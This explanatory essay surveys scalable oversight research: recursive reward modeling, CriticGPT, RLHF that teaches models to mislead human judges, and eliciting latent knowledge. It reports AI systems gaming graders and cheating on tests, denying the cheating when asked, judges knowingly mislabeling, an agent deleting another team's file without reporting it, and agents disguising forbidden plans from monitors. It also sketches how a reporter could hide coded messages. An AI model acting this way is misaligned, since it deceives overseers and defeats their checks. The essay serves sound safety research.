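His counterexample uses computer programs that eventually stop. Writing one is easy, since a single line is enough. But no method can determine, for every program, whether it stops.

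Critics replied that an overseer doesn't have to judge every possible program, because the overseer can ask for one that obviously stops and send back anything unclear. They also argued that reviewing a paper is easier than writing it, and that investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into committing it.

Wentworth answered that reviewing is easy only because nobody expects reviewers to catch everything. If missing one error meant a death sentence, almost nobody would feel competent to review. Checking becomes hard when work has to be free of every problem and an adversary may be looking for one the checker will miss. For the same reason, he thinks writing secure software is easier than verifying that a given piece of software is secure.

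One critic accepted that security is hard to verify in this sense, because an attacker can hide a flaw anywhere and the defender has to look everywhere. But the critic didn't think this mattered much, because overseers will have AI systems to help them look, and confirming a flaw is usually easy once a system points it out. The critic asked for an example of a vulnerability that people can't confirm even after someone explains it. Entries in a contest for programs with hidden malicious behaviour didn't qualify, because laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone pointed them out.

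Wentworth replied that people would rarely notice such cases even if they were common, so not having seen any is weak evidence. He suggested that the unreliability of juries shows how often ordinary people fail to recognise an error that a lawyer has pointed out. Another commenter objected that juries could be unreliable for other reasons. The critic's best answer was that in some fields the truth comes out later. For example, someone who can't persuade you that your system is vulnerable can still prove it by breaking in.

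That works only if testing is safe. Leike notes that if code might contain a trojan, people can't run it until they have reviewed it carefully, and rewriting it could be easier than finding a hidden flaw.

The critics mostly argue that a flaw is easy to check once someone has pointed it out, while Wentworth mostly argues that flaws can exist without being reported. Both can be right. As another participant observed, people could repeatedly fix problems that an AI system points out and still never have good reason to believe that the code does exactly what they want. Sending back unclear work also doesn't catch errors in work that seems clear.

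A more technical reply was that verifying is never harder than generating if we can choose any valid method of proof, because a verifier could ignore the proof and run the generator instead. That is correct, but an overseer who could do the AI system's work independently wouldn't need much help judging it.

### What early critics could point out

Two studies at OpenAI tested whether AI helpers find flaws that people miss. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), models criticised summaries of stories and articles. People looked for flaws either alone or with eight criticisms from a model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. They found about 50% more flaws with the criticisms.

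The researchers couldn't be sure that all of these were real flaws, so they also had people write misleading summaries, usually with one planted flaw each. Other people found the planted flaw 27% of the time without help and 45% of the time with it. That is a large improvement, but even with help they missed more than half of the flaws, on a task that wasn't very hard for people and had no time limit.

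Saunders and colleagues also compared the flaws a model could detect with those it could point out. A model wrote two answers to a question, and the researchers chose between them in two ways:

- by the model's own estimate of whether each answer contained a flaw;
- by having the model criticise each answer and a person judge whether the criticism was valid and how serious the flaw was.

If the model's estimates led to better answers than its criticisms did, it was probably detecting problems that it couldn't or didn't put into words. The estimates worked better for summaries and 3-SAT, a logic problem about satisfying a list of conditions, while the criticisms worked better for addition and multiple-choice reading questions. For summaries, the gap between the two stayed about the same as models got larger.

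The researchers give another possible explanation for the gap in summaries. The model may have picked up on the writing style of people whose summaries tended to be worse, without detecting any particular flaw. Their measure also relied on people's ratings, and the same study found that people miss many flaws. Leike later called the gap surprisingly small and said it had been hard to find a clean example in other tasks, but he was worried that it didn't shrink in larger models. If a model can detect that an answer is bad but can't explain why, the overseer has no specific criticism to check.

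*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to review code. Paid programmers inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each one. As they worked, they were supposed to check that an AI critic missed each bug at least once in three tries. Programmers then rated criticisms of the altered code, and the researchers trained CriticGPT on the ratings.

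CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than programmers who spent a median of 50 minutes on each review. On code with bugs that ChatGPT had made itself, raters preferred CriticGPT's reviews to human ones 63% of the time. CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT training examples that a first reviewer had called "flawless". People rechecked the examples where it reported a problem, and in 24% of these cases they agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without AI criticism, second reviewers gave such low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. Some of that difference may arise because CriticGPT chose which answers people rechecked.

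CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs much more often than people did. Critics that made more claims caught more real bugs but also reported more nonexistent ones. People working with CriticGPT reported fewer nonexistent bugs than it did alone, while catching a similar number of real ones.

An overseer can't penalise a helper for overlooking something nobody knows about. Inserting bugs is a good answer to this problem, because the researchers knew what CriticGPT should have found. But they could only measure how often it missed the kinds of bugs people thought to insert, in short pieces of code. McAleese and colleagues say that natural errors are quite different, and that they don't know whether critics like theirs would work as a step in recursive reward modeling. They also assumed, without testing it, that better reviews would lead to a better-trained model.

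### A good evaluator under training

An evaluator can be very accurate before training and much less accurate afterwards, even if it hasn't changed. Suppose a model does 1,000 tasks and 100 of its outputs are bad. An evaluator that passes every good output and 5% of the bad ones accepts 905 outputs, and only 5 of them, or about 0.6%, are bad.

Now train the model to produce whatever the evaluator passes. The 5 bad outputs that passed earned the same reward as the 900 good ones, while the other 95 earned nothing. If the model can learn to do those tasks properly, training will improve it. But suppose the tasks are too hard for it, and it can learn to make its failures look like the 5 that passed. In the worst case:

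| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Good outputs | 900 | 900 |
| Bad outputs | 100 | 100 |
| Bad outputs that pass | 5 | 100 |
| Share of all outputs that pass | 90.5% | 100% |
| Share of accepted outputs that are bad | 0.6% | 10% |

The developer sees acceptance rise from 90.5% to 100% and may think the model has improved. Retesting the evaluator on the original 100 bad outputs wouldn't reveal the problem, because it would still reject 95 of them. The 5% figure was measured on mistakes the model used to make. The model could also start failing on some of the 900 tasks it could do properly, if convincing failures were easier to produce there than good outputs.

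Leike and colleagues knew of this danger in 2018. They reproduced a result from Atari games in which an agent trained against a fixed reward model, and its predicted score kept rising while its actual score collapsed. They wrote that such exploits may be "the greatest weakness of reward modeling". One remedy they suggested is to keep collecting human feedback during training so that people can correct the reward model when the agent finds a loophole, which works only if people recognise the loophole.

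### Higher approval, no better answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) showed that people may not be able to judge a model's output reliably. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model against a reward model that has learned from human judgements. Wen and colleagues used two tasks with known answers. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program.

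For the reading task, the researchers tried one reward model based on careful judgements of similar arguments and another based on the general preferences of chatbot users. For programming, they had found that people mostly test a program on a few simple cases, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests. 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which. They had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program, and earned more for correct verdicts.

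| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, careful judgements | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Training barely increased how often the outputs were correct. When the reward was based on careful judgements, people chose the wrong answer 58.5% of the time, which is worse than a coin toss.

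Nobody told the models to mislead. Before training, their arguments for wrong answers were often inconsistent, and some switched from defending one answer to defending the other. After training, the arguments were more consistent and the evidence the models invented was more convincing. Before training, faulty programs usually failed the first test an evaluator wrote. After training, some passed all three to five of the evaluator's tests, even though the model had never seen them. The programs were also harder to read, so people relied more on testing.

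When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness directly, the model became more accurate, and its wrong outputs misled people much less often. This suggests that the imperfect reward caused the problem, rather than reward training itself. The models were small, with about seven billion parameters, and the judges might have done better with more time. The judges also had no AI helper, so the experiment tests ordinary rather than recursive reward modeling.

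The Google DeepMind experiment on debate training comes closer to one step of recursive reward modeling. Its critic protected the judge only after the researchers limited how much the critic could write.

### Models and their graders in 2026

By 2026, automated tests graded much of AI agents' work, and agents often passed the tests without doing the work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. When agents were told that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work.

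Rejecting a cheat reduced copying but didn't stop it. When agents saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 34% when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. Agents who had seen an accepted cheat also cheated more on a new problem, 70% of the time compared with 32% for agents who hadn't. These agents learned from a shared record and not from training, so the results don't show what reward training would do. But they suggest that in any scheme where agents see one another's work, a helper that catches a bad method may also show it to others.

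Recursive reward modeling relies on helpers to report the flaws they find. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which all five models cheated on cybersecurity tasks and most wouldn't admit it when asked. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a monthly research summary, reports case studies in which judges based on Claude knowingly gave wrong labels up to 86% of the time when the right label would have trained away behaviour the judge endorsed. The 86% comes from the worst cases and is a poor guide to how often a typical helper would do this. But a helper that behaved this way could find a flaw, recognise it as serious, and still not tell the overseer.

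The same summary describes an experiment in which researchers gave OpenAI's o3 model beliefs about what its grader rewarded. As reward training went on, o3 increasingly followed the grader. If that is typical, a model trained by reward may learn to work out what its grader rewards, even where that differs from what the developer intended.

Measuring cheating requires recognising it, and Efroni (2026) notes in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that people and AI judges can both be unreliable at this. The benchmark therefore builds known loopholes into programming tasks, so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. Like inserting bugs into code, this gives a reliable count of the known loopholes that agents use but misses any that nobody planted.

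In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published results for 20 models on a test of cheating. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. The test counts three things as cheating: tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that undermines it. In one run, an agent told to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

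OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen, both released in November. This wide range is evidence that capable models don't all have to game their graders to a similar degree. The results don't show which differences in training caused the variation.

A low rate is good evidence that a model rarely uses the kinds of shortcut that the 25 scenarios can reveal. But if the rate carried over to ordinary work, an agent doing a million tasks would still cheat on about 8,000 of them. And if a model had learned to cheat in ways that Gray Swan's checks don't detect, those runs would count as honest.

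## AI-run alignment research: whether reviewers can tell sound work from plausible work

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike wrote that recursive reward modeling, which he never expected to work indefinitely, only has to work long enough for people to use it to supervise AI systems doing alignment research. Those systems could then help with the harder problems that follow.

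### The plan

Leike proposed building an AI system that can produce most alignment research, so that people can spend their time evaluating it. The system wouldn't have to be perfectly aligned. It could work without an internet connection, and people would discard any result they couldn't rigorously evaluate. Its most urgent task would be to make its successor more aligned than itself. Leike wanted people to examine that work especially closely, because a system could use its influence over how people build its successor to gain power.

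In May 2026, Aleksandr Bowkis and three colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (Buhl, Pfau and Irving) published a detailed critique of such plans, *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. They describe the plan as a chain:

1. People confirm that a first system, Agent 0, is not scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective.
2. Agent 0 and human researchers work out how to align Agent 1 and collect evidence about it.
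3. They combine the evidence into an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that Agent 1 is not scheming.
4. If the estimate is high enough, developers deploy Agent 1, which helps to assess Agent 2, and so on. Agents do more of the research each time.

The chain is safe only if the assessments are calibrated, meaning that about 99% of the agents given a 99% chance of not scheming are in fact not scheming. But reviewers can only observe whether an assessment convinces them, so the plan depends on the premise that convincing assessments are calibrated. Leike's 2022 argument supports the weaker claim that alignment research is easier to evaluate than to produce.

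### Leike's concession

Most of Leike's evidence that work is easier to evaluate than to produce comes from other fields, such as sport, consumer products and peer review. He writes that this evidence doesn't imply the same is true of alignment research, though he thinks it points strongly that way. His essay also contains some evidence against the claim, since he says alignment researchers largely disagree about whether any given piece of conceptual work is real progress.

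He then considers what would follow if he were wrong and alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to produce. A person who solved the problem couldn't convince anyone else, because nobody could tell whether the solution was any good. Every developer would have to find a solution independently, so research done entirely by people would fail for the same reason.

This is a good reply to anyone who would rely on human research but distrusts AI-run research only because research is hard to judge. But Leike's concession is about good work that fails to convince anyone, while Bowkis and colleagues worry about bad work that convinces everyone. Automation could make such bad work more common even if reviewers remained just as good at recognising a correct solution.

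### Tasks on which people are reliably wrong

Bowkis and colleagues divide research tasks into crisp and fuzzy ones. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing code for an experiment, has clear criteria for success, and experts agree on whether someone has met them. A fuzzy task has no such criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, few people could define what makes a picture show a bus, but nearly everyone can tell whether it does.

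The critique concerns hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria and "for which human judgement is systematically flawed". Bowkis and colleagues give the example of nineteenth-century physicists, who widely accepted without good evidence that light travels through an invisible medium, the aether. Experiments and a better theory eventually led physicists to abandon the idea. Alignment researchers can't count on correcting a mistake in time, because they might discover it only after deploying a dangerous system.

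Two tasks of this kind matter most for a safety assessment. The first is judging how much researchers can learn about a powerful system from substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, because they can't safely give the system a chance to cause a catastrophe and see what it does. The second is combining many pieces of evidence that may share weaknesses. Even crisp work contains fuzzy decisions. An agent that tests a model for bad behaviour has to choose which behaviours to look for and how to interpret an ambiguous response.

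### Why reviewers might miss more errors in AI research

People make errors on these tasks too. Bowkis and colleagues give four reasons in their abstract why reviewers might miss more of them when AI systems do the research:

- Training on human approval removes the errors that people notice and leaves the ones they don't.
- AI systems make mistakes that people wouldn't, so reviewers may not think to look for them. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model under test that it is being tested.
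- A solution for very capable systems may depend on arguments that people can't follow.
- Agents that share weights, training data and training methods are likely to make the same mistakes, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between independent researchers.

Their introduction adds the volume of research, which puts reviewers under pressure to work quickly and makes hidden connections between results harder to spot.

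The first reason has the best experimental support. In the 2024 experiments on reading and programming, training models on an imperfect reward led people to approve many more wrong outputs. The second reason seems less certain, because a strange mistake can also be easier to notice. As for the third, Leike's proposal to discard such arguments would be safe, but the plan would produce nothing people could use if every workable solution depended on them.

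None of this requires a deceptive model. Bowkis and colleagues set aside the possibility that agents sabotage the research. They also set aside the possibility that nobody finds a solution, because people would then at least know they had failed.

### How ten sound papers can support a bad assessment

An assessment can be badly wrong even if the uncertainty estimate in every paper it is based on is accurate. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that the next agent is not scheming but all rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave.

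As a hypothetical example, suppose ten papers each propose a method that would wrongly clear a scheming agent 30% of the time, and each paper reports that rate. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten methods clear a scheming agent is 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million. Now suppose there is a 5% chance that the theory they share is wrong, in which case all ten methods clear the agent. The chance that a scheming agent passes is then about 5%, more than 8,000 times higher, even though each method's error rate is still 30%. The reported rates are correct, but multiplying them wrongly assumes that the errors are independent. Correlated errors limit majority votes in debate for the same reason.

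Reviewers could rely on a few key papers to see the connections between papers more easily, but if an agent picks the key papers, reviewers have to trust its choice. Connections can also appear suddenly. For example, if a new agent learned to manipulate its own training, every paper that had assumed this was impossible would become unreliable at once.

Debate and recursive reward modeling would break the assessment into smaller questions, but this wouldn't remove the problem. The answers are probabilities that depend on one another, and Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing protocols have no satisfactory way to combine them.

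### What experiments can settle

The best reply to doubts about reviewers is that they can run a paper's code, repeat its experiments and test its method on new cases, rather than rely on how convincing it is. They can also use AI critics, which caught more inserted bugs than paid programmers did in the CriticGPT study. Human research has undetected errors too, as Bowkis and colleagues accept, so AI-run research should be compared with what people would produce in the same time.

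Leike made much of this case in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026). He says researchers can now measure progress in several areas, including scalable oversight and the alignment of production models. For results that are harder to judge, he suggests that agents could try many ideas, filter the findings and replicate the most interesting ones many times. He also argues that people will be able to follow the work of a human-level automated researcher, because alignment research is their own field. But he concedes that his team made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, though it worked on them for much of 2025.

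Replication is good at removing errors due to chance, but if the same model repeats an experiment with the same flawed design, it will probably get the same wrong answer. Pfau raised a similar objection in the comments, that closely related models would make the same subtle errors, with no independent group to catch them. Leike agreed that this was worth worrying about. He expected that people would keep reviewing the important results for some time, and could adjust their instructions to the models when they noticed a shared error. Those adjustments would not address shared errors that people missed.

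The two sides are mostly talking about different parts of the work:

| Part of alignment research | What reviewers can test | What they still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Proving a stated theorem | Every step, with a proof checker | Whether the theorem is about the right property |
| Reducing a known bad behaviour | The method, on new tests and other models | Whether the tests reflect behaviour in real use |
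| Attacking a safeguard | Whether an attack works | What it means if no attack works |
| Studying a weaker model | Whether the result replicates | Whether it applies to a stronger model |
| Assessing overall safety | Some of the evidence | How the evidence fits together, and whether anything is missing |

Leike's case is strongest in the middle column, while the critique is about the right-hand column. Leike says his team spends only a small fraction of its time on decisions based on research taste. But the time a decision takes is a poor measure of its importance, because even a decision as important as whether to deploy a system might take only an afternoon.

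### How one laboratory checked 1,601 methods

An August 2026 study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner), used agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to look for training methods that reduce ten known problems, such as deception and sycophancy. The agents worked mainly on small open models and proposed 1,601 methods, far more than people could check by rerunning them.

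People checked the tests instead. Before admitting a benchmark, they inspected about 25 of its questions and 25 model responses. Most of the other checks were automatic:

1. The agent described its method in a short paper, which the system froze before anyone saw results.
2. One monitor, also based on Claude Opus 4.8, read the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on test data. Another checked that the paper matched the code.
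3. A separate program scored the trained model, including on a benchmark the agents never saw.
4. Afterwards, a monitor searched the record of each agent's work, including its reasoning, for signs of cheating.

The leading method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten problems. The best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They outscored ideas from 28 experienced researchers on the seven problems for which the researchers proposed any, though the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. This is good evidence that agents can do useful alignment research when tests can measure success.

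The last monitor found cheating in 39 cases, or 2.4%. Most involved rerunning the same method in the hope of a lucky score, but in eight the agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. One lucky rerun reached the top three for its problem, but none of the 39 became a reported result. The monitor was the same model as the agents, so it may have missed cheating that their shared training made hard for it to recognise. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most cases, because Claude's reasoning still tends to reveal such attempts, but warns that this might not be true of future models.

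Chen and colleagues are only partly right in saying that an objective benchmark, rather than a fallible person, decides whether a fix works, because a language model graded some of the benchmarks. In the main behavioural audits, Claude Sonnet 4.6 both ran the conversations and scored them.

The results also illustrate, on a small scale, the problem of combining evidence. A method failed the capability check only if a model's score fell by more than the margin of error, about 11 to 13 points for instruction-following. All ten reported methods passed, and Anthropic says in its summary that the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities". But instruction-following scores fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. If the methods had no real effect and the runs were independent, all ten scores would fall about once in a thousand times. The runs shared a test, and some shared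 a starting model, so the true probability is higher, but the pattern still suggests a real decline. Chen and colleagues report these falls in an appendix and say that the check "rules out a collapse rather than certifying that capability is unchanged".

To test one step of the chain, the researchers also had Claude Sonnet 5 spend about 60 hours looking for ways to align an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Its best solution closed 65% of the gap to a perfect audit score, compared with 72% for the released model. But Sonnet 5 was optimising that same audit score, so this result is weaker evidence about new situations than the results on the hidden benchmarks. A version of the study with a narrower title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), warns that the findings may not generalise to open-ended research that is hard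 to supervise.

### More work to check, or work that is harder to check

Scientists in other fields are also finding that checking limits what they can do with AI. In *AI in Science* (September 2026), Codreanu, Imas and colleagues report a survey of 637 scientists in the US and UK. They conclude that as AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later stages, such as testing and checking.

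Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* reports that about 44% of surveyed scientists said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage over the past two years, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. Among those who saved time by using AI, 46% spent more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output. Hall notes that the researchers recruited participants through online panels, which may have overrepresented frequent AI users.

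AI could make alignment research harder to review by increasing the hours needed for checking, or by producing errors that reviewers can't recognise. Suppose a team checks ten results a month, at two hours each. If AI raises the number of results to 40, checking takes 80 hours instead of 20. It would also take 80 hours if there were still ten results but each took eight hours to check. More reviewers or faster tools would help in both cases. But if reviewers can't recognise the errors at all, extra hours only make them more confident in a wrong verdict. Bowkis and colleagues worry about this last case.

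The growing backlog fits the first explanation, that there is more output to check. The time spent on checking fits either explanation. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that the survey didn't measure the quality of the untested hypotheses. Health and life scientists spent the largest share of their saved time on checking, which for them can mean laboratory experiments. These experiments were already slow and expensive before AI, and they can show that a prediction is wrong however convincing it looked. So the survey supports the claim that checking has become a bottleneck, but provides little evidence that people are getting worse at recognising errors.

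The volume of work to review matters much less when machines can check it. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) reports that automatic proof checking has removed a critical bottleneck in theoretical computer science. There is no equivalent automatic check for an overall safety assessment.

Bowkis and colleagues propose an experiment that would test the second explanation more directly. One team would have an AI system hide errors in a collection of research papers, and another team would look for them with AI assistance. Keeping the number of papers and the reviewing time fixed would separate the effect of harder errors from that of a larger workload. But the results would cover only the kinds of error the first team thought to plant, a limitation shared by the tests of CriticGPT that used inserted bugs.

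## Eliciting latent knowledge: reporting what is true or what people would believe

A reviewer who can't find the flaws in an AI system's work could ask the system whether there are any. The system may have learned enough about the subject to answer correctly, but if people trained it by marking its answers, it may have learned to give whatever answers they would believe. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), written for the non-profit Alignment Research Center, described this problem. Latent knowledge is information about the world that a model uses internally but doesn't include in its outputs.

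### A diamond, a camera and two reporters

Their example is a vault that protects a diamond. It has a camera and a great many moving parts, which people don't know how to operate, so an AI system operates them. It works like this:

1. A model called the predictor takes the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show if the vault carries them out.
2. People rate the predicted footage, and another model learns to predict their ratings.
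3. The system searches through many sequences of actions and carries out the one whose footage has the best rating.

One plan stops a thief, while another lets the thief take the diamond and puts up a screen showing a picture of it. Both produce good footage. People can't tell the plans apart, because the actions are too complicated to follow and the footage looks the same. But the predictor must have taken the screen into account to predict that the camera would keep showing a diamond. Christiano and colleagues say that, in this sense, it "knows" about the tampering.

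People would therefore add a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. They can't grade its answers when they can't tell what happened, but they can train it on easy cases, such as ones where a weak AI system runs the vault and any tampering is obvious, and hope that it will also answer hard questions honestly.

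This training could produce either of two reporters. The direct translator finds the parts of the predictor's state that represent the diamond and puts their contents into words. The human simulator uses only the actions and the predicted footage, and answers with what a person would conclude from them. The table shows how each would answer the question "Is the diamond there?"

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
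|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond present, camera intact | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| Diamond stolen, camera intact | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| Diamond stolen, camera covered clumsily | An obvious photograph | No | No |
| Diamond stolen, camera tampered with undetectably | The diamond | No | Yes |
| Diamond present, camera tampered with to show a theft | An empty pedestal | Yes | No |

A person labelling these cases would always give the human simulator's answer. In the first three rows, that answer is correct and both reporters get full reward. In the last two, the person is fooled, so only the human simulator is rewarded, even though its answer is wrong. If people label 10,000 cases and are fooled in five, the human simulator matches all 10,000 labels and the direct translator matches only 9,995.

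Christiano and colleagues suggest several ways to remove such errors. People could label only the cases they are confident about, AI critics could point out how a label might be wrong, and researchers could recheck the few examples with the most influence on what the reporter learns. But even perfect labels on easy cases fit a reporter that says what is true and one that says what people would believe equally well, so the result depends on which one the training method happens to favour.

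*ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* describes the same tie for a language model that answers people's questions. If the model has learned to say what the questioner is most likely to believe, it will claim to be completely honest. When asked for an important insight, it will blame all problems on the questioner's outgroup.

### A game between a builder and a breaker

Christiano and colleagues test ideas by playing a game on paper. A builder proposes a way to train the reporter. A breaker then describes a predictor for which this training could produce a bad reporter. The breaker has to show that the model understands the question, that its answer is clearly wrong, and that it knows the answer is wrong.

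"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" usually models the predictor and the person as each reasoning with a Bayes net, a network of variables connected by arrows, in which each variable's probabilities depend on the variables that point to it. The person might have one variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's pack". The predictor might have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there. The direct translator would search these points for the diamond and report which of the person's categories its location falls under.

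Any possible predictor counts in this game, however unlikely it is. A counterexample therefore shows that a strategy isn't guaranteed to work, but the strategy might still work on the models developers actually build. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" justifies this strict standard by the risk that a method suited to today's systems could stop working with little warning soon after AI systems surpass people.

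### Better labels

One way to distinguish a reporter that reports what is true from one that reports what people would believe is to get correct labels for cases that would fool an observer. A trusted person could operate the vault, try to deceive other people, and then label what really happened. Suppose people could think of 100 weaknesses in the camera's software. The operator uses number 9, while an observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing. A reporter that imitates the observer will get the label wrong.

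The breaker replies with a better human simulator, which reasons as well as possible using everything people understand. This simulator checks all 100 weaknesses and finds number 9, but it would miss an attack based on something no person knows, such as an obscure fact about transistors that lets harmless-looking actions corrupt the computer's memory. The direct translator would report that attack, but the training data contains nothing like it because the operator could never have planned it.

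AI assistants could teach people what they are missing. Christiano and colleagues generously assume that methods such as debate and recursive reward modeling produce assistants that do science well and describe the results honestly. Even so, training a model on data may be a much more efficient way to gain some kinds of knowledge than doing science. For example, training a network to predict how proteins fold could take far fewer resources than training one that can also explain why they fold that way. If resources are limited, the predictor might contain knowledge that the assistants can't yet teach anyone.

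The builder's next idea is imitative generalization, which searches directly for the changes to people's model of the world that would most improve their predictions. If it worked, people would learn as efficiently as the predictor. But the best model for making predictions might not include the concepts "diamond" or "robber." People could then predict the footage extremely well without knowing whether to label the diamond safe or stolen.

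*ARC's first technical report*, a short announcement from the Alignment Research Center, describes the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI system's model of the world and a person's. Researchers call this problem ontology identification. It also matters for the proposals in earlier sections, because it could remain even if debate and recursive reward modeling worked as well as their supporters hope.

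### Penalties on the wrong reporter

If both reporters fit the labels, training could still favour the honest one by penalising some other feature of the human simulator.

The human simulator must contain a whole model of how people reason, while the direct translator needs only a kind of dictionary, so a penalty on complexity should favour the translator. But the dictionary may grow with the predictor. Suppose the human simulator needs a billion parameters whatever the predictor's size, and the dictionary needs one for every hundred in the predictor. The penalty then favours the human simulator once the predictor has more than 100 billion parameters.

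Penalising computation time has a similar problem, because looking things up in an enormous predictor can take longer than working out what a person would think. However, the translator can reuse work the predictor has already done. Christiano and colleagues consider this counterexample much weaker than the earlier ones. They couldn't rule out that some set of training questions would be hard enough to make honesty faster.

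*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* also considers rewarding reporters that use only the early steps of the predictor's computation, since the predictor has to work out what happens to the diamond before it can work out what the camera will show. This could fail if a thief first tampers with the camera and then takes the diamond only if nobody will ever find out. Once the tampering is complete, it is clear that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet whether it is. A reporter trained to use only early steps could then say the diamond is safe as soon as the predictor has worked out that either the diamond will stay or people will think it has.

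Training could also penalise reporters that work with many predictors. The direct translator depends on the details of one predictor, as a dictionary works for only one language, while the human simulator would work with any predictor that produces footage. However, a human simulator could avoid the penalty by quickly checking that it is connected to the expected predictor and giving nonsense answers if it isn't. If the predictor is simple to describe, this check adds very little complexity.

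### Looking for inconsistent stories

A human simulator produces a believable story for each case separately, so its stories may not be consistent with each other. In an example from Christiano and colleagues, a robber will take the diamond unless the vault stops them. Some of the vault's plans include a harmless-looking step, X, such as repeatedly reading one location in memory. X is part of a way to hack the camera. The predictor has this information, but people don't.

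When a plan includes X, the predictor gives a 49% chance of tampering and a separate 1% chance of stopping the robber, so the diamond looks safe about half the time. People think each has a 1% chance. If they see a safe diamond, they conclude that one or the other happened and consider both equally likely. The reporters' answers over many such plans would be:

| | Direct translator | Human simulator |
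|---|---|---|
| Camera tampered with | 49% | 25% |
| Diamond really safe | 1% | 25% |
| Both, if the two were independent | 0.5% | 6% |
| Both, according to the reporter | 0.5% | Under 1% |

The human simulator almost never reports both explanations together, because either one is enough to explain the footage. No single answer looks wrong, but the pattern across answers reveals the simulator, and training could penalise that pattern.

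The breaker responds with a reporter that detects such patterns and adjusts its stories to remove them. This reporter needs information about where people's expectations are wrong, which it might get from a model only twice as large as the person's. Using that model would add little computation if the predictor were a trillion times as large as the person's model. Christiano and colleagues say that this argument is far from conclusive, and that some consistency check might still make honesty require much less computation than lying. They compare this to complexity theory, where a verifier who questions two provers separately can check many claims outside PSPACE, because the provers can't easily agree on a false story without communicating.

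### The prize entries

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center invited proposals from the public. Its *ELK prize results* reports 197 entries, 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions, for a total of $274,000. The prizes went to ideas that survived every counterexample published by then, but all of the main families of ideas later faced new counterexamples.

One family of proposals started from pairs of cases with identical footage, in which the diamond is safe in one and stolen in the other. The human simulator has to give the same answer for both, while the direct translator gives different answers. Training could therefore reward reporters whose answers differ between cases with the same footage.

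A bad reporter can earn this reward by using the predictor's state as a random seed. Suppose a person watching the footage would be 90% sure the diamond is safe. The reporter answers "yes" for 90% of possible seeds and "no" for the rest. Over 1,000 cases with the same footage, including 500 thefts, it reports about 100 thefts, and only about half of them are real. Its answers vary with the predictor's state but contain no information about whether the diamond is safe.

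Other entrants asked for answers that help a second AI system, for example to guess the predictor's internal state. Random answers would be much less helpful. But the reporter could hide a code in its choice of words, or in its answers to questions that people can't check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. Even with fixed wording and consistency checks, the reporter might still be able to vary enough details to send a message.

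Another idea was to start with a predictor so simple that honest translation is the easiest thing for the reporter to learn, then make the predictor more complex in small steps and adjust the reporter each time. This fits a common hope among machine-learning researchers that a system trained to be honest early will stay honest because each update is small. The Alignment Research Center objects that the predictor might acquire a new way of making predictions. Even if the new method's influence grew gradually from zero, the reporter would need a second way of translating as soon as the method appeared. Adding a human simulator for the new part could be easier than learning to translate it, and the reporter would then be honest about only some of the predictor's knowledge.

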